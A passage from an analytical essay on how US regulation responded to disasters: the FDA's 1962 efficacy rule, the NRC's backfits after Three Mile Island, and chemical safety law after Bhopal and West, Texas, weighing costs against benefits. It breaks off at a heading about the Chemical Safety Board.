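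The amendments also delayed new drugs. The average time the FDA took to approve one rose from 7 months before the amendments to 27 months by 1967. Critics called the result the "drug lag", because patients in Britain and elsewhere could get useful medicines years before Americans could. The lag was especially bad for heart disease. The Cato Institute's *Rx more regulation or better therapies* reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while they continued to appear in Britain, and only two drugs for irregular heartbeat from 1962 to 1975. The agency's incentives also favored delay. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, remarked that Congress had held hundreds of hearings on drugs the agency had approved but rarely, if ever, one on its failure to approve something.

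### Mulligan's reassessment

Mulligan returned to Peltzman's question in 2021 with two newer cases. One was generic drugs, copies of medicines whose patents have expired. The FDA has already certified the original as effective, so barriers to selling the copy do little to protect patients. After the agency sped up its reviews in 2017, more generics went on sale and prices fell. Mulligan estimated that the gain from extra competition exceeded the loss from weaker incentives to invent new drugs.

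Mulligan's other case was the COVID-19 vaccines. The harm from delaying them is easier to estimate than the harm from Peltzman's 25 missing drugs a year, because it is hard to say what those drugs would have treated. Mulligan assumed 500,000 deaths a year, a vaccine that prevents 90 percent of them, and a value of $2.1 million per death, which is low because most of the victims were old or already ill. On these assumptions, a six-month delay costs the United States about $470 billion. He adds that people waiting for an approved treatment turn to untested substitutes, among which he includes school closures.

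The vaccine figure shows how much delay can cost when a product works. It is less useful for deciding whether to require proof, because people learned how well the vaccines worked only from large controlled trials. The law also allowed companies to move quickly: Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020 and had emergency authorization by December. Mulligan has good evidence that particular barriers were too high in the 2010s and in 2020, but neither case fixes the problem with Peltzman's counterfactual estimate of how many drugs the 1962 law prevented.

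### The argument over efficacy since 2024

Hooper and Henderson want the FDA to judge safety alone. They argue that doctors already find out what works by trying it, and more than one in five outpatient prescriptions is for a use that the FDA has not approved. They repeated the proposal in the *Wall Street Journal* in June 2026. Lachman Consultants' *If a product is found to be safe should we just forget* (2026) called the proposal a big step back. In September, Rangan's *Changing What We Ask Of The FDA* (2026) offered a compromise that would set a basic safety standard for drugs that private buyers pay for and keep full efficacy review for those that Medicare and Medicaid cover.

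Hooper and Henderson also blame the 1962 law for the high cost of drug development. By their figures, the inflation-adjusted cost per approved drug rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion by the early 2010s. The law is very unlikely to explain most of that increase, since costs kept rising for decades after it took effect.

Defenders of the rule doubt that safety can be judged separately from effectiveness. Craven (2025), in *Experts warn against decoupling safety and effectiveness from FDA approval*, describes an argument by Patricia Zettler and colleagues in a medical journal that all drugs carry risks, and no risk is acceptable if the drug does nothing. One of their examples is thalidomide, which the FDA approved in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, and later for a blood cancer, under strict controls that include regular pregnancy tests. They think a regulator that looked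 only at safety would probably have kept it off the market.

Zettler and colleagues do not think anyone would produce good evidence about a drug once it is on sale, because patients who can simply buy it have little reason to join a trial in which they might not get it, and the company has little reason to finish a study that could ruin its sales. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, gives a recent example. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, over the objections of some of its own experts, and required a further safety study. By the fall of 2025 the study had enrolled 21 of its 300 planned patients, and the FDA has since identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug. This is only one case, but Hilzenrath found that many such studies are late. This seems to me the weakest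 point in the proposal, because it relies on learning after approval, which the existing system already does badly.

### Looser standards under the same law

Congress has never repealed the efficacy rule, but officials and legislators have made it easier to satisfy. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offered tax benefits and exclusive marketing rights to companies that developed treatments for rare diseases. Under pressure from AIDS patients, who might die before trials finished, the FDA widened access to unapproved drugs in 1987 and began helping companies design faster trials in 1988. In 1992 it introduced accelerated approval, which can be based on an indirect measure, such as a laboratory result, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company is supposed to confirm the benefit afterward.

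The most disputed use of this route was for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment. In *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, Herder (2023) argues that the FDA's priorities need structural reform. He warns against designing that reform around one notorious drug, as he thinks people tend to do with thalidomide.

The ordinary standard has also loosened. The FDA long expected two well-controlled studies for each new drug, although Filter's *FDA Drops Drug-Approval Standard From Two Controlled Trials to One* notes that this was a default and never a strict requirement. In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced that one study would normally be enough. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA to drop 2-study requirement, eyes broader OTC access* reports that about 60 percent of first-of-a-kind drugs in the previous five years were approved on the basis of a single study. Kaplan (2026), in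 *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one study had been the most common number since 2017. Removing the efficacy requirement altogether would take an act of Congress.

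## Three Mile Island and the refitting of American reactors

Congress had to pass new laws in 1938 and 1962 before the FDA could demand better drug testing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, already had the power to order changes in almost any plant before the accident at Three Mile Island. It used that power heavily afterward, although the accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

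The accident began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, at one of the two reactors on Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* gives the sequence:

1. The pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators could no longer carry heat away from the reactor, which shut down automatically. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needed cooling.
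2. Pressure rose in the pipes around the reactor, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.
3. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. No instrument measured the water in the reactor vessel itself, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank, which looked high enough.
4. The operators worried that the tank would overfill, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The water in the vessel fell, and the fuel overheated and partly melted.

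About 2 million people lived close enough to receive some radiation. Their average dose was about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Federal agencies, the state and several universities looked for physical harm and found negligible effects. Three Mile Island was a near miss for the public but a financial disaster for the owner, which lost a nearly new reactor and faced a cleanup that took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

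### The earlier accident at Davis-Besse

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its report of October 1979 described a very similar event 18 months before the accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The same kind of valve had stuck open, and the operators had cut back the emergency water for the same reason. But Davis-Besse was running at only 9 percent of full power, and after about 20 minutes someone closed a backup valve. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memo that the same event at full power might well have damaged the fuel. Both the company and the NRC investigated, but neither told other utilities what their operators should do if it happened again.

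The stuck valve and the operators' likely mistake had both been documented before the accident, but the NRC lacked a reason to treat them as urgent. It had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe and given much less attention to accidents that built up from small faults and misread instruments.

The Kemeny Commission thought the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It put much of the responsibility on the people who had trained them badly and given them unclear procedures and a confusing control room. It also criticized the NRC, whose main offices rarely shared information. The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the five commissioners who ran the agency, but Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more authority. The commission also warned that regulations could become so numerous and complicated that following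 them would distract people from safety.

### The Action Plan and the industry's own inspectors

In May 1980 the NRC published an Action Plan with 176 items, many of which dealt directly with what had gone wrong. Utilities had to improve the training and staffing of their control rooms and install better instruments. They also had to be able to analyze a sample of the reactor's cooling water within an hour of an accident, because radiation at Three Mile Island had prevented anyone from doing so for several days. Because the emergency response had been confused, each plant also needed an emergency operations facility where company staff and government officials could work together. The NRC expanded a program, begun in 1977, that stationed inspectors at the plants, and it set up an operations center staffed around the clock.

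The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the progress of the NRC and the utilities six years after the accident. GAO (1985) recommended that the NRC give Congress an item-by-item account of the whole plan. The NRC did so in January 1987.

By the end of 1979, the industry had created a second set of inspectors, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to a transcript published by the NRC, executives told the commissioners that within two months of the accident, many companies saw that they needed a way to help one another focus on safety. INPO evaluates plants and shares lessons from accidents and near misses. Sharing such lessons earlier might have prevented the mistake at Three Mile Island.

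INPO can't revoke a license, so it relies on peer pressure. At a closed session each year, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the companies' chief executives see a ranking of their plants from best to worst. They have a strong reason to care about the lowest-ranked plants, because an accident at one could turn the public and the NRC against all the companies. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the industry calls them "hostages of each other". Such shared risk is unusual. A chemical company, for example, can often blame an accident on the competitor that had it, and may even gain customers as a result.

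### What Congress refused

Congress looked ready to go further than the NRC. Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts proposed a six-month moratorium on construction permits for new reactors, and in May 1979 the Speaker of the House expected it to pass. The moratorium would have held up six reactors in four states, according to a newspaper report that month, *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants*. A spokesman for Boston Edison, the majority owner of one of the reactors, called the idea silly and accused its backers of looking for votes.

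In the first big vote, in June, the House rejected by 235 to 147 an amendment to stop the NRC from licensing plants in states without an approved evacuation plan. The League of Conservation Voters' *Emergency Evacuation Plans for Nuclear Plants* (1979) noted that 25 states with nuclear plants, including Pennsylvania, had no such plan. In July the Senate voted down a moratorium by 57 to 35, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1979 Scorecard Vote* (1979). Markey's version reached the House floor on November 29, a month after the Kemeny report, and lost by 254 to 135. The environmentalists who lobbied for it conceded in the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979) that it was partly symbolic. The NRC had already stopped issuing construction permits while it studied the accident, and only six to eight plants were close to asking for one.

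Congress was more willing to demand information. On the day the House defeated the moratorium, it voted 217 to 161 to make the NRC report which reactors complied with which safety rules. The agency did not know, and according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1979), it testified that finding out would take 33 people the full 120 days that the amendment allowed. The House also voted 350 to 10 for another $5 million to train inspectors, according to Matthew Kahn's *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (2007), a statistical study of how Congress votes after disasters.

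In June 1980 the House approved the final version of the NRC's budget law by 386 to 9. According to the summary in Voteview's *96th Congress > House > Vote 951* (1980), the law raised the maximum fine for a violation from $15,000 to $100,000 and ordered a safety evaluation of every operating plant. It also made an emergency plan a condition of a license, which the House had refused to do a year earlier. This time, however, a utility could write its own plan if the state or county had no satisfactory one, so a state that opposed a reactor could not block it just by refusing to plan.

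The law had consequences, but Congress left most of the expensive engineering to the NRC. This made the response faster than a series of new statutes would have been, and nobody had to persuade a majority of legislators that a particular valve or gauge was worth its price.

### How the NRC imposed a backfit

A backfit is a change that the regulator requires in a plant it has already licensed or allowed a utility to start building. A formal rule dating from 1970 let the NRC require backfits that would provide "substantial additional protection". By 1985 the government had used the rule only once, in 1973, when the NRC's predecessor ordered improvements to a reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City. The owner closed the reactor rather than pay for them.

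In practice backfits came about less formally, as GAO's *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985) explains. The NRC's regulations were quite general, so its staff wrote detailed guidance on how to satisfy them. Utilities were not formally required to follow the guidance. But a utility needed an operating license when it finished a plant, several years after receiving its construction permit, and the staff judged the plant by the latest guidance rather than the guidance in force when construction began. The staff could also apply the latest guidance when a plant shut down for refueling or major work and needed permission to restart.

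An idle reactor is extremely expensive, so installing the equipment was usually cheaper than arguing. A company that argued also risked looking careless about safety. Of the 29 backfits that GAO examined in detail, 22 came from staff documents rather than regulations. The NRC's top staff official said publicly that the agency had as many as 87 ways to send utilities a new requirement.

The staff did not have to show that backfits were worthwhile, and some clearly weren't. GAO's best example is a test of emergency diesel generators, which power the cooling systems if a plant loses outside power. Until 1977 utilities only had to start each generator once a month. The NRC then required them to bring the generators to full power within ten seconds, which GAO compared to starting a car and immediately driving it at highway speed. If a generator failed more than once in 100 tests, the utility had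 to test it more often, eventually every three days. Some utilities thought they had to start the engines cold. The tests wore out the generators, and by 1983 an NRC technical committee had concluded that the tests were making them less reliable.

The diesel test predates Three Mile Island, so the accident did not cause it. The water-level gauge is a better example of a requirement imposed in haste after the accident. Operators had uncovered the fuel because they did not know how much water was in the reactor. In 1980 the NRC ordered utilities with similar reactors to install a gauge by January 1982, before anyone knew whether a reliable one was possible. By the end of 1983, 21 of the 53 reactors had the equipment and none was using it. One plant had spent as much as $7 million. Installing the gauge could mean drilling into the reactor's piping, and leaks from the new equipment shut one plant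 for ten days. Two members of the NRC's advisory committee warned that relying on an ambiguous reading was "to play with fire".

The NRC reviewed the gauge in 1982 and still expected it to bring substantial safety benefits. This was reasonable, because the gauge addressed the accident's immediate cause more directly than almost anything else in the plan. The mistake was setting the deadline before the engineering existed. Utilities had similar trouble with the emergency operations facilities. In January 1980 the NRC told them to build the facilities within a mile of the plant, but in November it decided they should be more than five miles away. Two companies that had already built theirs expected to spend another $2 million to $3 million per plant on shielding.

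The number of changes was also a danger. Senior NRC managers visited 12 utilities in 1981 and heard that companies were postponing major maintenance to meet the agency's deadlines. The managers reported that the pace of new requirements had created "a potential safety problem of unknown dimensions".

### What the backfits cost

The industry estimated that backfits would cost as much as $90 million at each of the 35 oldest plants. This estimate covers every backfit the utilities reported, including many that the NRC had ordered before Three Mile Island, though people sometimes attribute the whole amount to the accident. An NRC task force collected the figures, which are not adjusted for inflation.

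| Backfits at 35 reactors | Total | Average per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the accident, through 1982 | $520 million | $14.9 million |
| All others, through 1982 | $1.5 billion | $42.8 million |
| Work still to do on backfits already ordered | $1.2 billion | $37.2 million |

The accident accounted for only about a quarter of the money spent through 1982. Much of the rest went to protection against fire, earthquakes and sabotage. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, for instance, disabled critical safety systems and led to years of costly changes.

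Even the total overstates the cost of the NRC's new rules. GAO looked more closely at seven of the plants and found that 35 percent of the reported cost was for checking or restoring compliance with licenses the utilities already held. Fixing a pipe support that wasn't built as promised, for example, isn't really a cost of a new rule.

However, the figures omit indirect costs and the extra radiation received by the workers who installed the equipment. Utilities had to buy electricity elsewhere while a plant was shut for the work. Plant staffs also doubled or tripled after the accident, and their salaries recur every year. The figures also leave out the 33 reactors still under construction in 1985, where changes may have been more disruptive.

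The response as a whole looks defensible on what officials knew in 1980, though some parts of it do not. If the average of $14.9 million per reactor held for all 86 reactors running in 1985, accident-related backfits cost about $1.3 billion through 1982. Preventing one more accident like the first would have saved roughly that much in cleanup and the value of a reactor, even if it again hurt nobody. Officials had reason to expect another, because American reactors had run for a combined total of only about 400 years when the accident happened. At one partial meltdown every 400 reactor-years, a fleet of 86 would have one about every five years. However, a single accident is a very poor basis for estimating a rate, and the $1.3 billion leaves out indirect costs and everything spent later.

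### Did the accident end reactor building?

Orders for new American reactors collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, although many people date the end of American reactor building to it. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, only two in 1978, and none for decades after the accident in 1979. They eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The oil crisis had slowed the growth in electricity demand, and high interest rates made it very expensive to borrow for a project that might take ten years.

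Costs had also been rising quickly. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries by "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if the builder paid no interest. Among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, the cost per kilowatt nearly tripled, rising about 23 percent for each year later that construction began. For the roughly 50 reactors under construction at the time of the accident, it rose more slowly, by 5 to 10 percent a year, but from a higher level. The most expensive of these cost several times as much as any in the earlier group.

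This comparison has two weaknesses. A reactor begun in 1970 and still unfinished in 1979 was probably in trouble already, so we should expect the later group to be more expensive whatever the NRC did. Overnight cost also excludes interest during construction, which is one of the main ways the accident could have made plants more expensive. If new requirements delay a half-built plant by three years, the owner pays three more years of interest. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler made this objection in a published reply to the study. The study gives good evidence that rapid cost growth began before the accident, but it probably understates what the accident added.

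In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as engineering and supervising workers, rather than from reactor equipment. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell that keeps radiation in, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Workers were also far less productive than the industry had assumed.

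Some of those soft costs may come from regulation. When the NRC changes a requirement halfway through construction, engineers have to redraw the plans while the crew waits. But poor management can cause the same costs, and it is hard to distinguish the two causes in the cost data. Experience abroad suggests that Three Mile Island did not make rising costs inevitable. Lovering and her coauthors found much milder increases in several other countries and a decline in South Korea, though engineers there also knew about the accident.

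The accident hurt the industry's reputation. Polls cited by Kahn show that support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57 to 46 percent within about two months, while opposition rose from 30 to 45 percent. Investors also had a new reason for caution, because they had just seen a utility lose a reactor in a morning. But utilities finished many of the plants they had already started, so more than a hundred reactors were running by 1990. Markey's moratorium would have delayed six reactors. It was voted down, but their owners canceled all six anyway. The accident probably made the unfinished plants more expensive and a recovery in orders less likely, but American utilities would probably have ordered very few reactors in the 1980s even without it.

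### The 1985 rule and later retreats

The rollback began within three years of the accident. In November 1981 the House voted 304 to 90 to keep a provision letting the NRC issue temporary operating licenses before public hearings finished, as Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 277* (1981) records. That year the agency also created a committee of senior managers to review backfits that applied to many plants. Staff kept imposing other backfits outside the new system, partly because they could not agree on what counted as one.

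The NRC settled that question in October 1985 with a rule that defined a backfit as any new or changed regulation, or new staff interpretation of one, that it imposed after granting a construction permit. Before requiring a backfit, officials had to show in a written analysis that it would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justified the cost. This was roughly the reverse of the 1938 drug law, which had made companies show that a new product was safe, because the regulator now had to show that a change to an existing reactor was necessary.

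Public interest groups objected that plants licensed years earlier would fall behind current standards. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the rule, and in 1987 a federal court struck it down because it might have let the NRC consider cost even when a plant fell below the legal minimum for safety. The NRC reissued it the next year with an exception for such cases. The revised rule seems a sensible correction. It would have made officials examine the diesel test before the test damaged any generators, and it still let them order changes that a plant needed to be adequately safe. But the cost of a rare accident is much harder to estimate than the price of equipment, so a cautious analyst could reject many good precautions.

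A heavy backlog also limited what the NRC achieved. GAO's *Management Weaknesses Affect Nuclear Regulatory Commission Efforts To Address Safety Issues* (1984) found that the agency was resolving safety issues faster than before the accident, but that new issues, many of them from the accident, were arriving faster than it resolved them.

The NRC weakened its requirement for emergency plans when it threatened to keep finished plants closed. State and local officials refused to help plan for Seabrook, in New Hampshire near the Massachusetts border, and Shoreham, on Long Island, because they did not believe the surrounding areas could be evacuated in time. The League of Conservation Voters' *1987 Scorecard Vote* (1987) describes the NRC's proposal to license such plants without the officials' cooperation. The agency adopted the change that year and licensed Seabrook in 1990. Shoreham's owner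 agreed to close it before it operated commercially. In 1992 the House voted 254 to 160 to let the NRC issue one license for both building and operating a new plant, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. This reduced the leverage the NRC's staff had held over utilities with a finished plant waiting to open.

The worst lapse came at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. In 2001 the NRC learned that similar reactors had cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year, but agreed to let it run until February 2002. When workers inspected the lid, they found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general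 later concluded that concern about the owner's finances had influenced the decision to delay the shutdown.

The reforms that followed Three Mile Island were still in force while acid leaked for years at Davis-Besse. The NRC had resident inspectors there and could have ordered the inspection, and INPO had been reviewing the plant for years. Davis-Besse is only one plant, and American reactors have had no meltdown since 1979, but it shows that a utility and its regulator could again put off an inspection that cost money.

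The ADVANCE Act of 2024 went further, requiring the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It also cut fees for developers of advanced reactors. In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and required the agency to finish revising its regulations by November 2026. The agency also had to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk. In the order, Trump blames the agency for the fact that only two reactors it authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Given the history of reactor orders and costs before 1979, the agency's conduct is at most part of the explanation.

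During a lapse in government funding, the NRC's web page for its *Three Mile Island Accident of 1979 Knowledge Management Digest* (2016) carried a notice that listed work on the executive order among the activities that would continue. By then, demand for electricity had changed the politics of nuclear power. In 2024 the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which had closed in 2019, agreed to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft.

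The equipment that utilities installed in the 1980s will mostly stay, because removing it would save little. Inspections, drills and extra staff cost money every year, so they are easier to cut. INPO may also be vulnerable, since membership is voluntary. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join. The older utilities founded INPO after seeing in 1979 how one company's accident could hurt the rest, but the startups did not exist then.

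## Bhopal and American chemical safety law

Just after midnight on December 3, 1984, a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a storage tank in Bhopal, in central India. Kerin (2015) explains in *The evolution of process safety standards and legislation following landmark events* that water had entered the tank and started a reaction that produced heat. The refrigeration was off, the scrubber that should have neutralized the gas was on standby, and the flare that should have burned it was disconnected. The American company Union Carbide owned 50.9 percent of the business that ran the plant.

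Nobody knows how many people died. The Indian government first counted 2,259 deaths, and the state government later confirmed 3,787. India has since recognized more than 5,000 deaths for compensation. Campaigners put the toll above 20,000, including people who died of their injuries years later.

### Why an Indian disaster changed American law

Union Carbide had a plant in Institute, West Virginia, that made and stored the same chemical that leaked at Bhopal, which made it harder for American chemical companies to treat the disaster as a matter of bad management abroad. Within two weeks of the disaster, a House subcommittee held a hearing in Institute. The company stopped production there, spent about $5 million on safety improvements and resumed in May 1985. Federal inspectors had visited and raised no serious objection.

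On August 11, 1985, a tank at Institute leaked a mixture containing aldicarb oxime, another pesticide ingredient. About 135 people needed hospital treatment, but nobody died. Engineers learned little from the leak, but it badly weakened the industry's argument that such accidents did not happen in the United States, because both the company and the government had just checked the plant. Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, returned and proposed a fine of $1.4 million for 221 violations.

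Much of the evidence of danger was in existing records before Bhopal, but hardly anyone had tried to count the accidents. In January 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that methyl isocyanate had leaked at Institute, West Virginia, at least 28 times in five years. That autumn a study for the agency listed 6,928 American chemical accidents since 1980, which had killed 135 people.

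Unions and environmental groups also had a proposal ready. No federal law made companies tell their neighbors which dangerous chemicals they kept, but these groups had already won "right-to-know" laws in some places, including Philadelphia in 1981 and New Jersey in 1983. Bhopal gave them a reason to ask Congress for a national law.

### Disclosure first, engineering later

| Date | Measure | Time since Bhopal |
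|---|---|---|
| October 1986 | Right-to-know law: companies report chemicals and releases | 1 year 10 months |
| November 1990 | Clean Air Act amendments: Congress orders two safety rules and creates an investigation board | 5 years 11 months |
| February 1992 | OSHA's process safety standard, to protect workers | 7 years 2 months |
| June 1996 | EPA's risk management rule, to protect the public | 11 years 6 months |
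| January 1998 | The Chemical Safety Board opens | 13 years 1 month |
| June 1999 | Companies must comply with EPA's rule | 14 years 6 months |

The 1986 right-to-know law required companies to report the hazardous chemicals they stored and the toxic ones they released, and it set up local committees to plan for emergencies. It did not require companies to repair tanks or store smaller amounts of dangerous chemicals. The law passed after some close votes, as part of a bill to renew Superfund, the program for cleaning up toxic waste. Superfund's taxes had expired, so Congress was under strong pressure to pass a bill.

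Reporting costs companies much less than rebuilding. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) offers a rough modern comparison, estimating what companies would save if the agency withdrew various duties. They would save $12.7 million a year on giving information to the public and $214 million, about 17 times as much, on studying and installing safer technology. The 1986 law had a larger total cost because it covered many more companies, but the ratio helps explain why disclosure duties could pass within two years of Bhopal when engineering duties could not.

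Congress imposed the engineering duties in another large bill, the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which mainly addressed smog, acid rain and toxic pollution. By then workers had also died in explosions at American plants. An explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers in October 1989, and another at an ARCO plant near Houston killed 17 in July 1990. OSHA proposed its standard less than two weeks after the second explosion. EPA had also reported in 1989 that 17 American accidents in the previous 25 years had released chemicals in greater amounts and of greater toxicity than those at Bhopal. Favorable winds, containment and quick evacuations had prevented mass deaths.

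Kerin calls Bhopal a triggering event for the OSHA standard and the Chemical Safety Board. The disaster put chemical accidents on the agenda, but the long gap before either was created makes it doubtful that Bhopal would have been enough on its own. Bhopal and a near miss in the United States led to a disclosure law, but the expensive rules came only after explosions had killed American workers.

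### What the first rules cost

OSHA's standard made companies study how their processes could fail, test equipment, train workers and review any change to the plant before making it. They had until May 1997 to finish the studies. The agency estimated that compliance would cost nearly $900 million a year for the first five years and less than $500 million a year after that. It expected the standard to prevent 132 deaths a year at first and 264 a year later. By those estimates, industry would pay about $7 million per death prevented in the early years and less than $2 million afterward, which is good value by American regulators' usual standards.

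OSHA's estimate of deaths looks much too high, however. It assumed that 330 people a year were dying in the accidents it wanted to prevent, and that 66 a year would still die with the standard fully in force. The study for EPA had found only 27 deaths a year in the early 1980s, before either rule existed. Oil & Gas Watch cites EPA records of 99 deaths from 2004 to 2020, or about six a year. These sources cover somewhat different accidents, and the early records were incomplete, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. The standard may still have been worth its price, since the explosion at the Phillips plant alone destroyed roughly $700 million of property.

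EPA's rule added less, because its strictest set of prevention duties was essentially the same as OSHA's. It mainly added requirements to file a plan with the government, analyze the worst accident that could affect the neighbors, and coordinate with local emergency services. Congress had set a November 1993 deadline for the rule, and EPA missed it by more than two and a half years.

Congress began rolling back the program in August 1999, less than two months after the compliance deadline. It exempted many users and sellers of propane and other fuels. It also weakened disclosure, which had been the easiest part of the program to pass, by restricting public access to the worst-case analyses. Officials feared that terrorists would read them on the internet.

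### The remedy closest to Bhopal

The plant at Bhopal could have used methyl isocyanate as fast as it made it, so it did not need a large stock. Kerin quotes the safety engineer Trevor Kletz's remark that "what you don't have, can't leak" and writes that many companies reduced their stocks after the disaster. This approach, called inherently safer design, removes the hazard, so it still works when the refrigeration is off and the flare is disconnected.

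American law let companies decide whether to use safer alternatives. EPA considered requiring them to analyze such alternatives when it wrote the 1996 rule, but decided against it. Bayer, a later owner of the Institute plant, was still storing methyl isocyanate there in August 2008, when an explosion in another part of the pesticide unit killed two workers. The explosion threw debris toward a tank containing several tons of methyl isocyanate, but the tank held. Bayer stopped making the chemical in 2011, more than 26 years after Bhopal.

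The rules of the 1990s addressed many of Bhopal's other faults. They required companies to keep their safety equipment working and to think carefully before switching any of it off. But how well the rules work depends on inspectors finding the companies that don't follow them, and the post-Bhopal program had no equivalent of the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

### West, Texas, and a rule that keeps changing

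On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer dealer in the town of West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, including 12 who had come to fight the fire or help, and injured more than 260. The company had filed a risk management plan with EPA, but the plan dealt with its ammonia tanks, because EPA's rule applies only to listed substances and ammonium nitrate was not on the list. In 2002, the Chemical Safety Board had recommended that EPA and OSHA cover more chemicals that can react violently, but neither had done so.

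President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety rules that August. EPA did not publish its amendments to the risk management rule until January 13, 2017, a week before he left office. The amendments required some refineries, chemical plants and paper mills to analyze safer technology. Companies that had an accident would need an outside auditor, and covered plants would have to coordinate more closely with local fire departments. The agency estimated that the amendments would cost about $131 million a year and that accidents at covered plants caused about $275 million in damage a year.

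The new requirements fit the explosion poorly. EPA still did not list ammonium nitrate, and a fertilizer dealer would not have had to do the safer-technology analysis, which was the most expensive requirement. Better coordination with firefighters was relevant, since most of the dead had gone toward a fire without knowing what could explode, and it cost much less. Reformers had wanted a safer-technology requirement since Bhopal, and the West explosion increased support for it within the government, much as thalidomide had for Senator Kefauver's efficacy rule.

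The new rule was also easy to attack because federal investigators had announced in May 2016 that someone set the fire deliberately. Industry groups argued that EPA was regulating in response to a crime. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a plant where a fire can kill 15 people is dangerous whoever starts the fire. But it helped opponents petition for reconsideration. The Trump administration postponed the rule for 20 months, and a federal appeals court struck down the postponement in August 2018. By then EPA had proposed to repeal much of the rule.

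The agency published the repeal on December 19, 2019, and estimated that it would save companies about $88 million a year. Three weeks earlier, explosions had hit the TPC Group plant in Port Neches, Texas, according to Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. They injured several workers and forced many thousands of people to leave their homes, but did not stop the repeal. Most of the 2017 requirements never went into effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026).

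In March 2024 the Biden administration restored many of them and went further by requiring some refineries and chemical plants to install at least one practicable safety improvement as well as study the options. EPA estimated the rule's cost at about $257 million a year and gave companies until May 2027 to meet the most expensive requirements. In March 2025, under a new president, the agency announced that it would reconsider the rule.

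The proposal that followed in February 2026 would withdraw or soften the rule in 14 areas, saving a net $235 million to $240 million a year. More than 85 percent of the gross saving would come from the safer-technology duties. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) wrote that the comment period had closed and that it expected a final rule before the end of the year. Earthjustice, an environmental group that opposes the change, still called it a proposal in late September. EPA's decision will probably be challenged in court, because every version of the rule so far has led to lawsuits, most of them still pending but dormant, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

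As of late 2026, 13 years after the explosion that prompted the federal safer-technology duty, no company has had to meet it. Because the rules have changed, a company that started early on the 2017 or 2024 requirements may have wasted its money, so the sensible course is to wait. EPA now has to ask companies whether they have spent anything on compliance.

### Was the 2024 rule worth its cost?

EPA justifies the rollback partly by citing a lack of specific data showing that the requirements have reduced accidents or would do so. This argument is weak for requirements that have not yet come into force. State experience is more relevant, and in 2019 the agency pointed out that New Jersey's similar requirement had not clearly lowered its accident rate. But serious accidents are so rare that a worthwhile improvement could easily fail to show up in one state's record.

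The cost is a better objection. In 2024 EPA estimated that accidents at covered plants cause roughly half a billion dollars in damage a year. A rule that costs $257 million would have to prevent about half of that damage to pay for itself, which is a lot to expect from additions to an existing program.

The calculation changes if the rule also makes a Bhopal-scale accident less likely in the United States. American agencies value a prevented death at $10 million or more, so an accident that killed 4,000 people would do at least $40 billion of harm. If the rule prevented a quarter of the ordinary damage, or about $125 million a year, it would break even by also preventing one such catastrophe every 300 years. Nobody knows whether it would. The United States has had no chemical accident on that scale, which suggests that the risk is small, but the 17 large releases that EPA counted in 1989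 suggest that this record is partly luck. Reasonable officials could still disagree about the rule after reading the estimates published with each version.

### The Board that nobody quite abolishes

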